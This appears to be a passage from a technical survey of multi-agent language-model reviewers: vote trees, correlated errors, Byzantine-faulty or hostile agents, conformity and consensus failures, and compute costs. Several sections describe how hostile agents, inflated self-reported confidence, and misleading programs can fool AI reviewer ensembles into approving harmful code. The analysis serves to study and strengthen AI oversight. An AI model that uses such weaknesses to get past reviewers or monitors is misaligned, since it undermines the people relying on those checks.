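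Liu and colleagues also prove that m never exceeds √b, so s is at most 1/2. If doubling one agent's computation strengthens its signal by 41% or more, adding agents to a majority tree with one-bit reports cannot make it catch up. This comparison of exponents applies only to weak signals. For agents already right 80% of the time, it matters more whether the tree's fixed point exceeds the best accuracy one agent can reach.

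### What happens when the premises fail

The model's most doubtful premise is that correlation stays constant. As verdicts move up a tree, voting removes the errors that agents make separately and leaves the ones they share, so the remaining errors are more correlated. The table shows this effect in a tree with five reports per node and perfect messages. The agents are copies of the reviewer that misleading programs tend to fool, which has an average accuracy of 70% and a ρ of 0.30.

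| Layers | Agents | Model's prediction, constant ρ = 0.30 | Accuracy with misleading programs | Correlation between verdicts in that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 5 | 79.6% | 70.3% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 25 | 89.6% | 66.5% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 125 | 96.2% | 60.2% | 0.66 |

The prediction is too optimistic because the model draws a new common vote at every node, so a mistake shared within one team is independent of the mistakes in the next. With perfect messages, its deep trees approach 100% accuracy at any correlation below 1. In a vote without layers, the common-vote model limits a group of agents with individual accuracy 0.7 to 88% when ρ is 0.4. A hierarchy cannot create information, so the tree's advantage over that limit comes from assuming that the teams' mistakes are independent. Using different models or different evidence in each team would bring a real tree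 closer to that assumption.

The model also treats all nodes as identical vote-counters. A real hierarchy might put a stronger model at the top, or let each node inspect the program as well as the reports. Performance also depends heavily on whether each agent does new work. Liu and colleagues show that when agents only relay a verdict, each handoff multiplies the signal by γ, so 22% remains after three handoffs at γ = 0.6. In Anchan and Sen's bookkeeping task, by contrast, each agent in the chain processed five new transactions and wrote a short note for the next. The chain got the final balance exactly right for 64% of ledgers with 20 transactions, compared with 49% for one agent that read everything. With 100 transactions, the figures were 10% and 0%.

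The same experiment suggests that a fidelity of 0.6 is pessimistic for a plain verdict, since the notes carried the balance forward correctly in 299 of 300 trials. If "accept" and "reject" are passed up as reliably, three reports per node are enough to pass the threshold unless the agents are nearly identical. Reasons are harder to compress than verdicts, so a tree that passes up arguments may lose much more information.

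Reducing each report to one bit also discards evidence. If one reviewer in a team of five has a test that exposes the passwords and the other four vote "accept", the node passes up "accept", and no later node sees the test. Makur and colleagues report proofs that, in tree-shaped circuits with an odd number of inputs per gate, no other one-bit rule tolerates more noise than the majority. Richer messages might tolerate more. In a related problem, a true answer passes down a branching tree, each branch reverses it with probability (1 − γ)/2, and a reader who sees every copy at the bottom tries to recover it. The best possible reader succeeds when b × γ² exceeds 1, where b is the number of branches at each node. Three branches with γ = 0.6 meet this condition, since 3 × 0.6² = 1.08, although majority votes of three fail at the same γ.

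Language models can use some of the information that votes discard. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) compares a majority vote with a model that reads the logs of several agent teams before choosing an answer. Reading the logs solved more tasks than voting in many cases and no fewer in the others, but it solved fewer than always picking the best team's answer would have. Yang and colleagues audit reasoning trees by merging lines of reasoning that repeat one another and examining the points where the rest diverge, so a repeated mistake counts only once.

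### Evidence so far

Liu and colleagues checked the threshold only in simulation. They used five reports per node, a fidelity of 0.6 and agents that were right 52.5% of the time, and varied ρ from 0 to 0.8. The 50,000 runs matched the formula, and the transition near ρ = 0.24 became sharper as the tree grew from 10 layers to 30. The simulated agents followed the common-vote model exactly, so the match confirms the algebra but does not show whether language models behave this way.

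Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, calculated a threshold for how many others each agent must hear from before a group searching for a hidden answer eliminates wrong candidates faster than new ones appear. In groups of 40 agents that followed fixed rules, the measured thresholds closely matched the theory. With language models the match was mixed, because agents sometimes failed to share their results, copied one another's choices, or pursued strategies that helped themselves more than the group.

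Experiments with layered groups of language models have been small. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four copies of Qwen3.8-27B each held some of the facts needed to answer a question, and a reading limit kept any one agent from seeing them all. The agents organized themselves into relays, mostly trees with two levels, and did better than groups whose members could forward only their own facts. The trees combined different facts instead of votes on the same evidence, so the experiment does not test the threshold. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) compares four ways of connecting five agents, including a hierarchy, and finds similar accuracy for all four. Five agents are too few to form the repeated layers in which a signal would grow or collapse.

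A proper test would start by measuring the model's inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest giving one agent a known verdict, having it write a report of fixed length, and asking a second agent to read the verdict back. If the second agent is wrong a share x of the time, γ is 1 − 2x. They would estimate ρ from agents that report to the same node, and the table of misleading programs is a reason to do so separately at each layer. The test would then compare trees on both sides of the predicted minimum with a single agent and a plain vote that use the same number of tokens. If almost all verdicts are read back correctly, the researchers would have to shorten or garble the reports to push any tree below the threshold.

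For agents with accuracy 0.7, γ = 0.6 and independent errors, the model predicts 63.9% accuracy after three layers of groups of three and 74.9% after three layers of groups of five. About 400 labeled programs would be enough to detect this 11-point difference. Running both trees on these programs would take roughly 78,000 model calls. Anchan and Sen made 40,600 calls to their small model for about ten dollars.

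## Faulty agents and groups too large to agree

The agents in the previous sections made honest mistakes. An agent can also be broken, hijacked or built to mislead, and a group needs a minimum size to stay reliable with such members. A group can also be too large, because agents that have to agree on an answer may stop doing so as their number grows.

### Outvoting faulty agents

Let f (B in some papers) be the number of faulty agents in a group of N. Suppose a script counts the votes and each faulty agent always votes for the wrong answer, which is the most damage it can do in a plain vote between two answers. If every other agent is always right, the tolerance size is 2f + 1, because the agents that are right must outnumber the faulty ones.

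Changing the quorum does not lower this minimum. The quorum must be larger than f, or the faulty agents could reject a good program by themselves. It must also be at most N − f, or the honest agents could not reject a bad program without help. Both conditions can hold only if N is at least 2f + 1.

Because honest agents also make mistakes, 2f + 1 agents are too few. The group needs (N + 1)/2 correct votes, and these can come only from the N − f honest agents. With two faulty agents in a group of seven, at least four of the five honest agents must be right. If each is independently right 80% of the time, the group's majority is correct with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 73.7%.

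| Group size N | One faulty agent | Two faulty agents | Three faulty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 51.2% | 0% |
| 7 | 90.1% | 73.7% | 41.0% |
| 9 | 94.4% | 85.2% | 65.5% |
| 11 | 96.7% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| 13 | 98.1% | 95.0% | 87.9% |

The break-even size against a single honest agent is therefore five with one faulty agent, nine with two and thirteen with three.

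That comparison is unfair to the group. In a group of seven with two faulty agents, an overseer who could pick out an honest agent could also remove the faulty ones, and the remaining five would reach 94.2%. An overseer who doesn't know which agents are faulty can only pick one at random. That agent is right 0.8 × 5/7 = 57.1% of the time, so the vote is nearly 17 points better. Against a randomly chosen agent, the break-even size is three with one faulty agent, five with two and nine with three.

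If the number of faulty agents grows with the group, the outcome depends on their share. A large group reaches the right majority only if the expected number of right votes, p × (N − f), exceeds N/2. The faulty share must therefore stay below 37.5% at an accuracy of 0.8 and below 16.7% at 0.6. A company that draws reviewers from a pool in which 40% are faulty would do worse with each pair of reviewers it added.

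Less hostile faults do less harm. If the two faulty agents in the group of seven vote by coin toss, the majority is right 90.4% of the time. If they return nothing and the script ignores them, the majority of the other five is right 94.2% of the time.

Low quorums are especially sensitive to faulty agents. The nine reviewers from earlier sections each raise false alarms on 5% of good programs, and with a quorum of two they together reject 7.1%. If one reviewer always votes wrongly, that figure rises to 33.7%, because one false alarm from any other reviewer is then enough to reject a good program. Raising the quorum to three lowers the figure to 5.7%, but the group then catches 68.5% of bad programs, compared with 92.9% when all nine were honest and the quorum was two.

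### When agents must agree by exchanging messages

A script that counts the votes simplifies all of this. Suppose instead that several servers each run a reviewer and decide for themselves whether to install the program, but must all make the same decision. A faulty reviewer can then send "accept" to one server and "reject" to another.

In 1982, Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved the earlier rule, that N must then be at least 3f + 1, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. They described generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. In the basic version, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

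Three generals cannot be sure of agreeing on an order if one is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, or the commander sent two different orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so it must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the order it received directly. A treacherous commander can therefore make one lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

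The argument extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could use it by each simulating f of them. One traitor among the three would control only f of the simulated generals, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Four generals can reach agreement if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant passes the order it received to the other lieutenants, then follows the majority of the three reports it holds. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they make the same choice. More traitors require more rounds of forwarding. Passing on one order takes 9 messages among four generals with one traitor, and 156 among seven with two.

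Unforgeable signatures remove the 3f + 1 requirement. A lieutenant who receives two contradictory orders signed by the commander knows that the commander is the traitor. Ordinary software can sign messages, so a company that can't use a central script may still be able to avoid the larger group.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses groups of 2f + 1 language-model agents on the ground that model errors are "incorrect but not adversarial". It treats these errors like crashes, in which a machine stops. But a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as the coin-tossing and silent agents above illustrate. Voting among 2f + 1 agents with an honest majority works even against hostile agents when a trusted script counts the votes, because each agent casts only one vote and cannot tell different members different things. The argument's weaker premise is that every non-faulty agent is right.

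Lamport and colleagues stated the corresponding premise for computers, which is that majority voting assumes all working processors produce the same output from the same input. Two working copies of a language model may produce different outputs. Their theorem also guarantees only that the loyal generals act alike. They wrote that a few traitors can sway a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case "neither decision could be called bad." That is reasonable when both battle plans are defensible, but installing a program that exposes passwords is harmful even if honest reviewers are evenly split on it.

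### One flaw in every copy

Both minimums assume that f is limited. If every agent in the group is a copy of the same model, a program that fools one is likely to fool all of them. In that case f equals N, and no group size satisfies N ≥ 2f + 1.

The grouping argument from 1982 is a reason to count models instead of agents. If one model may have a hidden flaw, a plain vote needs at least three models with equal numbers of copies, and agreement by unsigned messages needs four. Nine reviewers built from three models are enough for a plain vote, since one flawed model accounts for three of the nine votes. But if those three votes are wrong and the other six reviewers are each 80% accurate and independent, the majority is right only 65.5% of the time. This figure is optimistic, because Kohli found that models from different developers share many errors.

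### Tests with language models

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, reported that language models can exceed the classical bound. They linked seven agents in various patterns, made between one and six of them "malicious", and let them exchange answers. With six malicious agents, the majority still solved 70–90% of a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers attributed this to the models' skepticism toward wrong messages.

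A simpler explanation is that the "malicious" agents were often right. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o mini, but had the same instructions to solve the problem. Before any exchange, the seven agents were right 63–71% of the time on average. The honest agent can contribute at most 14 points to that average, so the six malicious agents must have been right at least 57–67% of the time. The classical bound allows for members that do anything, including always being wrong.

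The test was also small, with ten questions for each subject, chosen because strong models tend to answer them correctly and weak ones don't. On ten safety prompts, where the agents' first answers were right only 23–34% of the time, the majority's final accuracy ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on which agents could communicate with each other.

In a second experiment, the six faulty agents' first answers were all wrong, yet every agent in a fully connected group finished with the right answer. The agents adopted whichever answer had the highest confidence score. A small classifier, trained on examples of right and wrong answers, computed the scores from each model's internal activity. The group could succeed with only one right agent in seven because the classifier gave that agent the highest score, and the number of votes hardly mattered. Ten successes out of ten is weak evidence, since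 a method that works 75% of the time has about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

Confidence scores are less trustworthy when agents report their own. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested self-reported confidence with four strong agents, two weak ones and one hostile agent that overstated its confidence. On 100 mathematics problems, the strong agents answered about 80% correctly on their own and 41–50% correctly after the exchange.

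In their alternative, each agent judges its neighbors' answers itself. In each round, an agent scores every answer it receives, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring ones if they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbors the designers expect, here three. After six rounds, the strong agents were still right 77–80% of the time, and the majority answer of the seven was right 79–80% of the time. The filter prevented the damage, but the group did no better than one strong agent and made 91 model calls per question.

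The method requires agents to be connected in such a way that discarding F neighbors cannot split the network into isolated parts. A fully connected group meets this condition when N is at least 2F + 1, the same minimum as for a plain vote. The method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent confident in a wrong answer can still discard the right ones, because it assigns the scores itself.

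A plain vote would have done better than filtered discussion in one of the paper's own tests. Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol each solved every problem from a recent mathematics competition on their own, and three hostile agents got every problem wrong, so a vote on the first answers would have been right 4–3 each time. After six rounds of filtered discussion, the majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10% for the older method. When the honest agents are a reliable majority, an overseer gains nothing by letting the faulty ones talk to them.

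Group size itself has had little testing. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven and nine agents, and with 30 problems per setting, the differences between the two sizes are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Groups that never settle

A group of agents may fail to agree even if none of them is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random whole number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number with a short justification, read the other proposals, and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if, when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, all its honest members held the same number and that number was one of their starting numbers. No agent had a reason to prefer one number to another.

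In 600 runs without faulty agents, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed groups had not finished after 50 rounds. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, 15.8%. Just mentioning that some members might be malicious lowered Qwen3-14B's success from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four faulty agents to eight honest ones. The faulty agents were weaker than the traitors in the 1982 paper because they could not send different messages to different members. They rarely got the group to settle on an invalid number, but they often kept it from settling at all. With up to three faulty agents, the group met the 3f + 1 requirement, but that only guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, and these agents were improvising instead of following one. Without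 faulty members, a fixed rule such as "adopt the lowest number proposed" would have let any group agree in one round.

The result may not carry over to stronger models. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in networks where each could see only its neighbors' choices. The agents earned something only if they all chose the same color, red or blue, but half would earn more from red and half from blue. Six open-weight models reached agreement in 7.6% of games, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 71%. People in similar experiments agreed in 18–95% of games, depending on the setup.

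Agreement depended on the shape of the network as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached agreement when the 36 agents formed nine tight clusters of four and could not send messages. In smaller networks of 20 open-weight agents, agreement was more common than with 36 agents in some arrangements and less common in others. An agreement limit therefore depends on incentives and connections, so a single number for each model would be misleading.

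### The majority-pull model

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* gives a mathematical account of the limit. Its experiments gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, labeled with single letters, neither of which was right. At each step, a script picked an agent, showed it a list of all the others with their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

Let m be the lead of the first opinion, as a share of the group. If 30 of 50 agents hold it, m is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. For nearly all the models tested, the probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

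P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(J × m)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. J is the majority pull, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At J = 0, each agent tosses a coin. With a lead of 0.2, an agent joins the majority 60% of the time if J is 1, 69% if J is 2, and 83% if J is 4.

The pull, J, has to pass two thresholds before a group agrees completely. When the lead m is small, tanh(J × m) is almost equal to J × m, so the lead becomes roughly J × m once everyone has updated. A small lead therefore grows if J is above 1, but if J is below 1, every lead shrinks and the group stays divided.

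A growing lead can still stop short of unanimity. When everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2J), so a group of N has about N × e^(−2J) dissenters at any time. That number falls below one when

J > (ln N)/2,

which is the paper's second threshold. It is 1.7 for 30 agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. At J = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and will soon have a moment with none. A group of 500 has about ten, and the wait for all of them to conform at once is impractically long. Below the threshold, the expected time to reach unanimity grows exponentially with N.

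For most models, the pull also weakened as the group grew. The critical size is the group size at which the pull drops to the threshold, which rises as the group grows. The paper estimates it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. When 150 copies of Llama 3 70B ran the procedure, they split repeatedly into smaller groups, and one subgroup of 25 quickly became unanimous.

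### Reading a long list

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the weaker pull in larger groups to the list of opinions that each agent reads. Models recognized a strong majority, such as 75% to 25%, at every group size, but had trouble with narrow majorities in long lists. When the prompt included the exact count for each opinion, GPT-4o's pull stopped falling with group size and its critical size disappeared. Asking GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, without asking it to choose one, gave similar results across group sizes, so the extra sentence in the prompt probably does not explain the change.

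Newer models may not have this problem. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly in these tests and showed no finite limit. DeepSeek's pull stayed at about 1.9 regardless of group size, and the paper also classifies it as having no limit.

That last conclusion depends on what counts as agreement. The re-analysis sets the critical size where J falls to 1, below which no lasting majority forms. The original study set it where J falls to (ln N)/2, below which the group can't become unanimous. If J stays at 1.9, a group keeps a majority of about 97% at any size, but it can't become unanimous above about 45 agents. That majority is enough for a company whose script counts votes, but a system that waits for every agent to agree might wait indefinitely.

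The two studies also report different limits. The re-analysis puts GPT-4o's limit at about 900, more than ten times the original figure. For Llama, it tested the later 3.3 version and found a limit of about 1,600. The earlier figure of about 50 for Llama 3 70B also comes from the re-analysis, while the original paper puts it at about 30. The re-analysis notes that its method overstates the pull in small groups, and it does not claim to match the earlier values. Neither set of numbers is reliable enough to use as a maximum group size, but an overseer who wants agents to know where the group stands can easily have a script count the votes and show them the totals.

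### Agreement on the wrong answer

The opinions in these experiments had no right answer, so the majority pull measures only how readily agents conform. A strong pull can leave a group unanimous and wrong, as discussion did in the experiments in an earlier section. If seventeen reviewers lean 9–8 toward the wrong verdict on a misleading program, a strong pull could turn their vote into 17–0. De Marzo told ScienceAlert (*1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*) that conformity alone can lead individually well-behaved agents into stable and harmful collective states.

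Stopping at the first majority is no safer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that answer 17, 17 and 13 to a mathematics problem whose correct answer is 13. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one of the two that answered 17 notices its error, and 13 becomes the majority answer. Some models change their answers far more often than others. After an exchange, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on one.

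Ruan and colleagues therefore accept an answer only after enough agents have kept it for several rounds. This protects against accepting a short-lived majority, but a stable majority can still be wrong. Their guarantees also cover only failed agents that stop responding, not ones that keep giving wrong answers.

Group size can even change which answer the agents settle on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose between two words. Both agents gained points if they chose the same word and lost points if they didn't, and each remembered its recent rounds. To simulate large groups, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of rounds, then used those probabilities in place of the models.

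Groups of 24 agents often favored a word more strongly than a single agent did. Groups sometimes developed a preference that single agents lacked, and sometimes settled on the word that single agents tended not to choose. For one pair of words, Llama 3.1 agents preferred the first word when choosing alone, but groups of six or more tended toward the second.

Larger groups also became more predictable. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs that ended on the favored word rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups grew. In small groups, early chance matches can decide which word wins, but in large groups these average out, and the outcome depends on a slight tilt in how agents respond to what they remember. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. This is another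 quantity called a critical size, and it concerns consistency, since a group above it can be certain to choose the worse option.

A single agent's first answer would not reveal such a tilt, because an agent with no history may lean the other way. A pilot with three agents might also miss it. If an overseer's reviewers talk to one another, the safest test is to run the full group on programs with known verdicts. Flint and colleagues rewarded their agents for matching one another and gave them no evidence to weigh, so the effect may be weaker among reviewers who can point to a line of code.

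## What additional agents cost

Thirty reviewers that only vote cost thirty times as much as one. If they read one another's reviews over three rounds, the cost can approach a thousand times as much. Before paying, a company needs to know how the cost of each arrangement grows, and what one agent or a simple vote could achieve with the same money.

### Counting tokens

Let r be the share of an agent's tokens that it writes rather than reads. If a reviewer reads 1,000 tokens of code and instructions and writes a 1,000-token review, r is 0.5. A vote of N agents uses N times as many tokens as a single agent's answer.

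Discussion adds a great deal of reading. Over T rounds, N agents write NT answers, and in every round after the first, each agent also reads the latest answers of the N − 1 others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses the total as a number of independent answers:

NT + (T − 1) × N(N − 1) × r.

With r at 0.5, five agents that talk for three rounds cost 15 + 20 = 35 answers, and ten agents cost 30 + 90 = 120. If every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds, its own included, the cost becomes

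NT + ½ × N² × T(T − 1) × r,

which grows with the square of the number of rounds as well as the square of N.

| Group size N | Vote | Three rounds, reading the last round | Three rounds, rereading everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 180 |
| 30 | 30 | 960 | 1,440 |

The actual figure depends on r. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B used 19,571 tokens over three rounds, as many as 22 independent answers would use. The first formula then gives an r of about 0.18.

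The dollar cost of a discussion can grow more slowly than its token count, because the extra tokens are ones the agents read rather than write. If a provider charges a fifth as much for reading as for writing, the ten agents above cost as much as 60 answers instead of 120. Discussion also takes longer than voting, because its rounds must run one after another, while voters can all work at once. Debate before a judge normally has two debaters, so its cost depends on the length of the debate and how much the judge must read.

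*GroupDebate* (2024) measured the growth in tokens with GPT-3.5. Over four rounds, going from one agent to eight multiplied the tokens by 36 to 49, depending on the benchmark. With four agents, going from one round to four multiplied them by 17 to 29, while the first formula allows at most a factor of 13. The growth was steeper because the system also wrote summaries and carried earlier rounds forward.

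### The same budget for one agent

A group of agents may beat a single answer only because it used more computation. A single agent can use the same amount to think longer, or to answer many times and take the most common answer.

The group and the baseline don't need exactly equal budgets. To show that a group helps, a researcher needs a baseline with at least as large a budget. A baseline that did equally well on a smaller budget is enough to show that the group doesn't help.

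Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with results from *Debate or Vote*, averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 74.7% |
| Five agents, two rounds of discussion | 71.5% |

Discussion among five agents was 4.5 points more accurate than a single agent, but a vote by the same five agents before they read one another's answers was three points more accurate than the discussion. That vote was available partway through the discussion and cost about a quarter as much as the whole discussion if r is 0.5.

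With a fixed token budget, adding agents also leaves each one fewer tokens for thinking. Suppose five agents have 60,000 tokens for three rounds, and each call needs 500 tokens of instructions and produces a 500-token message. Instructions take 7,500 tokens and rereading earlier messages takes 37,500, which leaves each of the 15 calls 1,000 tokens for thinking and writing its message. Ten agents would need 150,000 tokens for the rereading alone.

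### What matched budgets show

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations and sorted the comparisons by baseline. Eight studies compared groups with repeated sampling or with a single agent on a matched budget. Across those 474 comparisons, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average, and in 74% they were no more accurate than the baseline. The ninth study, which compared systems of roughly similar cost, found the multi-agent systems 2 points more accurate.

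Five of the studies reported both a single pass and repeated sampling as baselines. Multi-agent systems beat the single pass in 123 comparisons and also beat repeated sampling in 70 of them. In the other 53, only 15 of the wins over the single pass were larger than the noise, so many of those wins were already doubtful.

The average of −4.2 points is not an estimate for multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were skeptical audits and one study supplied more than a third of the configurations. Without that study, the gap shrinks to 2.9 points. The gap was 5.1 points against repeated sampling but 1.2 points in the two studies that enforced a common limit on thinking tokens or on iterations. The audit is therefore better evidence that groups rarely beat a single agent with ample compute than that groups do worse.

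The size of the token budget also mattered. In Tran and Kiela's study, which matched thinking tokens, discussing groups led by 7.7 points when the whole system had only 100 thinking tokens, too few for either side to finish its reasoning. They trailed by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an equal-token test with 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Discussion among five agents was right 56.7% of the time. A vote of 16 independent answers was right 58.1% of the time and used 29% fewer tokens. The difference could be due to chance, but the test rules out an advantage for discussion of more than about 3.5 points. A system in which one more agent reads all the answers and combines them did 7.2 points worse than voting at equal token use. Skipping the discussion and counting the votes after the first round would have saved 78%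 of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which is well within the noise.

That test used only one small model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested others, including much larger ones, in the published version of *GroupDebate*. On competition mathematics problems, they compared a vote over forty answers from one model with a discussion among five copies of it, held in small groups over three rounds. The two methods had nearly equal budgets.

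| Model | One answer | Vote of forty | Grouped discussion | Tokens, vote and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.2% | 48.2% | 37.8% | 14,600 and 13,700 |
| GPT-4 | 46.4% | 62.8% | 57.2% | 15,300 and 15,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 84.4% | 86.0% | 33,200 and 24,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 56.3% | 71.7% | 89.0% | 64,500 and 58,100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 90.2% | 65,400 and 47,900 |

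Voting clearly beat discussion for the two older models, but the reverse was true for the two DeepSeek-R1 models, which reason at length before answering. This is the strongest matched-budget result in favor of discussion among these studies, but it is limited to one benchmark. On the other four, full-size DeepSeek-R1 scored at most two points higher with grouped discussion than with voting. A company that uses reasoning models as reviewers should test discussion on its own programs before ruling it out.

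### Many short attempts or one long one

Anchan and Sen ask when a vote of N agents beats one agent that thinks N times as long. In their model, longer thinking reduces the single agent's error rate, but only down to a floor. Their example uses the curve

error = 0.08 + 0.22 × e^(−b),

where b is the thinking budget. One unit of thinking leaves an error rate of 16.1%, and unlimited thinking leaves 8%.

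Each voter gets one unit, and the voters' errors follow the common-vote model. As N grows, the vote's error rate approaches ρ × 16.1%. A large vote has the lower error rate if ρ is below 0.08 / 0.161, or about 0.50. The table gives error rates and adds a ρ = 0.4 column to the original example.

| Group size N | One agent, N times the budget | Vote, ρ = 0 | Vote, ρ = 0.2 | Vote, ρ = 0.4 | Vote, ρ = 0.8 |
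|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.1% | 6.9% | 8.8% | 10.6% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 3.2% | 5.8% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| 7 | 8.0% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 13.2% |
| 11 | 8.0% | 0.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| No limit | 8.0% | 0% | 3.2% | 6.4% | 12.9% |

In this example, when the correlation is 0.2, the vote beats one agent that thinks longer on the same total budget at every group size. When it is 0.8, the vote loses at every size. At 0.4, about what Kohli measured across nine different models, the vote loses with three or five agents and wins with seven, so the break-even size is seven. With copies as alike as the Qwen3 models, whose correlation was about 0.95, the single agent would win at any size.

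The threshold of 0.50 holds only for the common-vote model. For other patterns of shared mistakes, if an agent's average error rate is ε, Anchan and Sen prove that the error rate of a very large vote is at most

ρε(1 − ε) / [ρε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²].

For an error rate of 16.1% and a ρ of 0.4, the vote's error rate could end up anywhere from zero to 32%, which is four times the single agent's. With enough agents, the vote is sure to beat the single agent, whatever the pattern of shared mistakes, only if ρ is below about 0.07. An overseer who has measured only the correlation often cannot tell whether the vote or the single agent is better.

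Anchan and Sen have not tested this part of their model on language models, and it covers only a plain vote. When votes pass through layers, the organization exponent determines whether a growing tree can overtake the single agent.

### When more agents use fewer tokens

The "attention tax" in the title of Anchan and Sen's paper concerns another use of extra agents, which is to divide a long task among them. An agent that works through a ledger one transaction at a time rereads everything so far at every step, so the tokens it reads grow with the square of the ledger's length. In their bookkeeping experiment, one agent read about 2 million tokens to process 100 transactions, while a chain of agents read about 200,000. Both wrote about 10,000. Provider discounts on repeated text would narrow the difference in price.

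The attention tax is the accuracy an agent loses as its context fills up, and the handoff tax is the accuracy lost when a note replaces the full history. Suppose that each token of context raises the chance of failure at a step by λ, each step adds k tokens, a note is s tokens long, and each handoff adds a chance of failure h. For small failure rates, a chain that hands over after every step beats one agent once the number of steps exceeds

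2(h + λs) / (λk).

With λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, the break-even point is 21.5 steps, so the chain does better from 22 steps onward. Handing over every four or five steps is better still because it requires fewer handoffs.

The model used measurements of one agent and of single handoffs to predict that the chain in the experiment would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The chain did outperform it at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, but these were the only lengths tested, so the experiment did not show where the switch occurs. For code review, this suggests dividing a very large program among several reviewers, provided that few flaws span parts assigned to different reviewers.

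### Cheaper discussions

If each agent reads only k others, the reading term in the cost formula falls from N(N − 1) to N × k. For ten agents that each read two others over three rounds, the total is 30 + 20 = 50 answers instead of 120, and it grows in proportion to N. Reading fewer agents reduces the total but doesn't necessarily make discussion worthwhile, since it did not make discussion outperform solo revision in the earlier experiments.

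In *GroupDebate*, agents discuss within small groups, and each group shares a summary with the others after every couple of rounds. With N agents in G groups debating for T rounds, the amount of discussion agents read within their groups grows as N²T/G. The amount of summary text they read grows as N × S × G, where S is the number of stages, each ending with an exchange of summaries. More groups mean less discussion to read but more summaries, and the total is lowest when G is about √(NT/S). For eight agents, four rounds and two stages, that gives four groups of two.

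The measured token savings from grouping agents are smaller than a comparison of growth rates might suggest. Liu and colleagues report up to 46.9% fewer tokens than full discussion. When six GPT-3.5 agents answered general-knowledge questions, two groups of three used 20,300 tokens and were right 76.1% of the time. Without groups, the agents used 36,000 tokens and were right 68.8% of the time. Three pairs used 18,600 tokens, with 74.7% accuracy.

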